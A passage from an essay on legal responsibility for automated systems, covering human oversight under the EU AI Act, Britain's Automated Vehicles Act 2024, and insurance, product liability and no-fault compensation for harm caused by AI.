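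Article 14 requires oversight suited to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, but it does not require a person to approve each decision. A program could therefore start a vasopressor by itself if trained staff could override the dose and stop the pump. The article doesn't define effective oversight for decisions that take effect before anyone can react. The most sensible reading is that people must then control the conditions in which the system acts and be able to shut it down.

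The AI Act mostly leaves motor vehicles to the EU's separate vehicle-safety laws, although the Commission must take requirements such as human oversight into account when it writes new rules under those laws. The 2026 amendment gave machinery similar treatment (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*).

Article 14 puts its main duties on companies and hospitals, which can prevent much harm through design, training and staffing. But if a hospital names a doctor as the person who can override the program, she risks becoming a "moral crumple zone", the obvious person to blame when a patient dies. The hospital should have to show that she had the time and information to catch the program's mistake. Bauer doubts that regulators can easily check this, because they can see that a hospital assigned and trained someone but not whether that person can do the job.

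### Britain's driver who is not driving

For most of the history of motoring, the law made the driver responsible for controlling the vehicle. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which binds Britain and most of Europe, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. An amendment in force since 2016 allows driving systems that meet international technical rules or that the driver can override or switch off. Another, in force since July 2022, treats the requirement for a driver as met while an automated system is driving in compliance with national law, but it applies only in countries that have such laws.

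Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* allows the government to authorise a vehicle as self-driving, for specified places and circumstances, if it can travel safely and legally without anyone watching the road in case they need to intervene. The safety principles used to assess this must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a higher standard than Millar and Kerr's, which requires only that the car be safer than the average driver.

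Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the man behind the van would be a "user-in-charge", and the way the car drives would not make him guilty of an offence. He would still have to be fit and qualified to drive, and would remain liable for matters such as unpaid tolls. He would also commit an offence by using a car in an obviously dangerous state. If a garage had fitted the wrong tyres, he would be liable only if a careful user would have seen the danger when he switched the system on.

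The car can ask its user to take over, but a last-moment request does not shift the blame to him. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government must require, as far as reasonably practicable, that the user have enough time to prepare and take control, that the car keep driving safely while he does, and that it cope safely if he fails to respond. He loses his legal protection when the time runs out, unless the offence results from the car's failure to cope. Rules like these would make the company responsible in one of Porter's examples, where a car is slow to detect a child among the shadows of trees and then gives its user too few seconds to take over.

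A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, must take general responsibility for keeping each authorised car up to standard. If the car commits a traffic offence, the government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation without the company's agreement. A regulator with that power could act against cars that drove past stopped school buses without waiting for an injury. The Act also makes it an offence to give false safety information or to withhold safety information, and senior managers can be personally liable.

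Most of this is still in the future. The Act bars the government from authorising any vehicle until Parliament has approved the safety principles. Lightwood (2026) told Parliament in June, in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, that the principles would come before it in 2027. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, CMS expects the full system in the second half of 2027. The draft does not cover handing control back to the user, which the government's consultation paper, *Automated Vehicles*, leaves to other rules.

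One part of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is now in force. Companies have been able to seek permits for automated passenger services since 15 May (Digital Policy Alert, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force*, 2026). But Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reports that the first service, which uses Wayve's technology on Uber, runs instead under ordinary private-hire licences, which legally require a human driver.

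For decisions made in under a second, the British scheme for self-driving cars assigns responsibility better than a duty on the user to supervise the car would. The user is responsible for what he can control, such as his fitness to drive and the obvious state of the car, while the company is responsible for how the car drives. The scheme depends on a regulator that can recognise an unsafe system before it kills anyone, often using information from the company itself.

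### Who pays when nobody was careless

A person hurt by a self-driving car still needs compensation, even if the user is protected from prosecution. Under a separate British law of 2018, the car's insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was legally responsible. The victim doesn't have to find out whether the software or the user made the mistake.

The EU relies more on product liability, which makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products even if they were not negligent. Its new directive covers software and AI, and member states must apply it to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Bauer notes that it includes duties to disclose evidence and lets courts presume that a product was defective or caused the harm when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove. A separate proposal on AI liability would have eased other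 problems of proof, but the European Commission dropped it in 2025.

These rules put the cost on companies that can test and repair their products. A family whose relative died because the program counted fluid she never received would have a strong claim, since the company could have found and corrected that fault. But the claim requires a defect. If all the data were correct and the program chose a vasopressor because most patients like her do better on it, a court might find no defect, even though the choice was wrong for her.

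Berz suggests that no-fault compensation may be worth considering in some fields when it is impractical to establish who was responsible. Such a scheme would pay patients without requiring proof of fault or a defect. If it covered only machines, however, it could discourage hospitals from using the better decision-maker. Suppose the program chooses the wrong treatment for 100 patients in 1,000, while doctors do so for 300 and are negligent in 50 of those cases. If the hospital must pay €10,000 for every mistake by the program but only for negligent mistakes by doctors, it pays €1 million when it uses the program and €500,000 when it uses doctors, even though the doctors make three times as many mistakes. To avoid this, the scheme would have to cover doctors' mistakes on the same terms.
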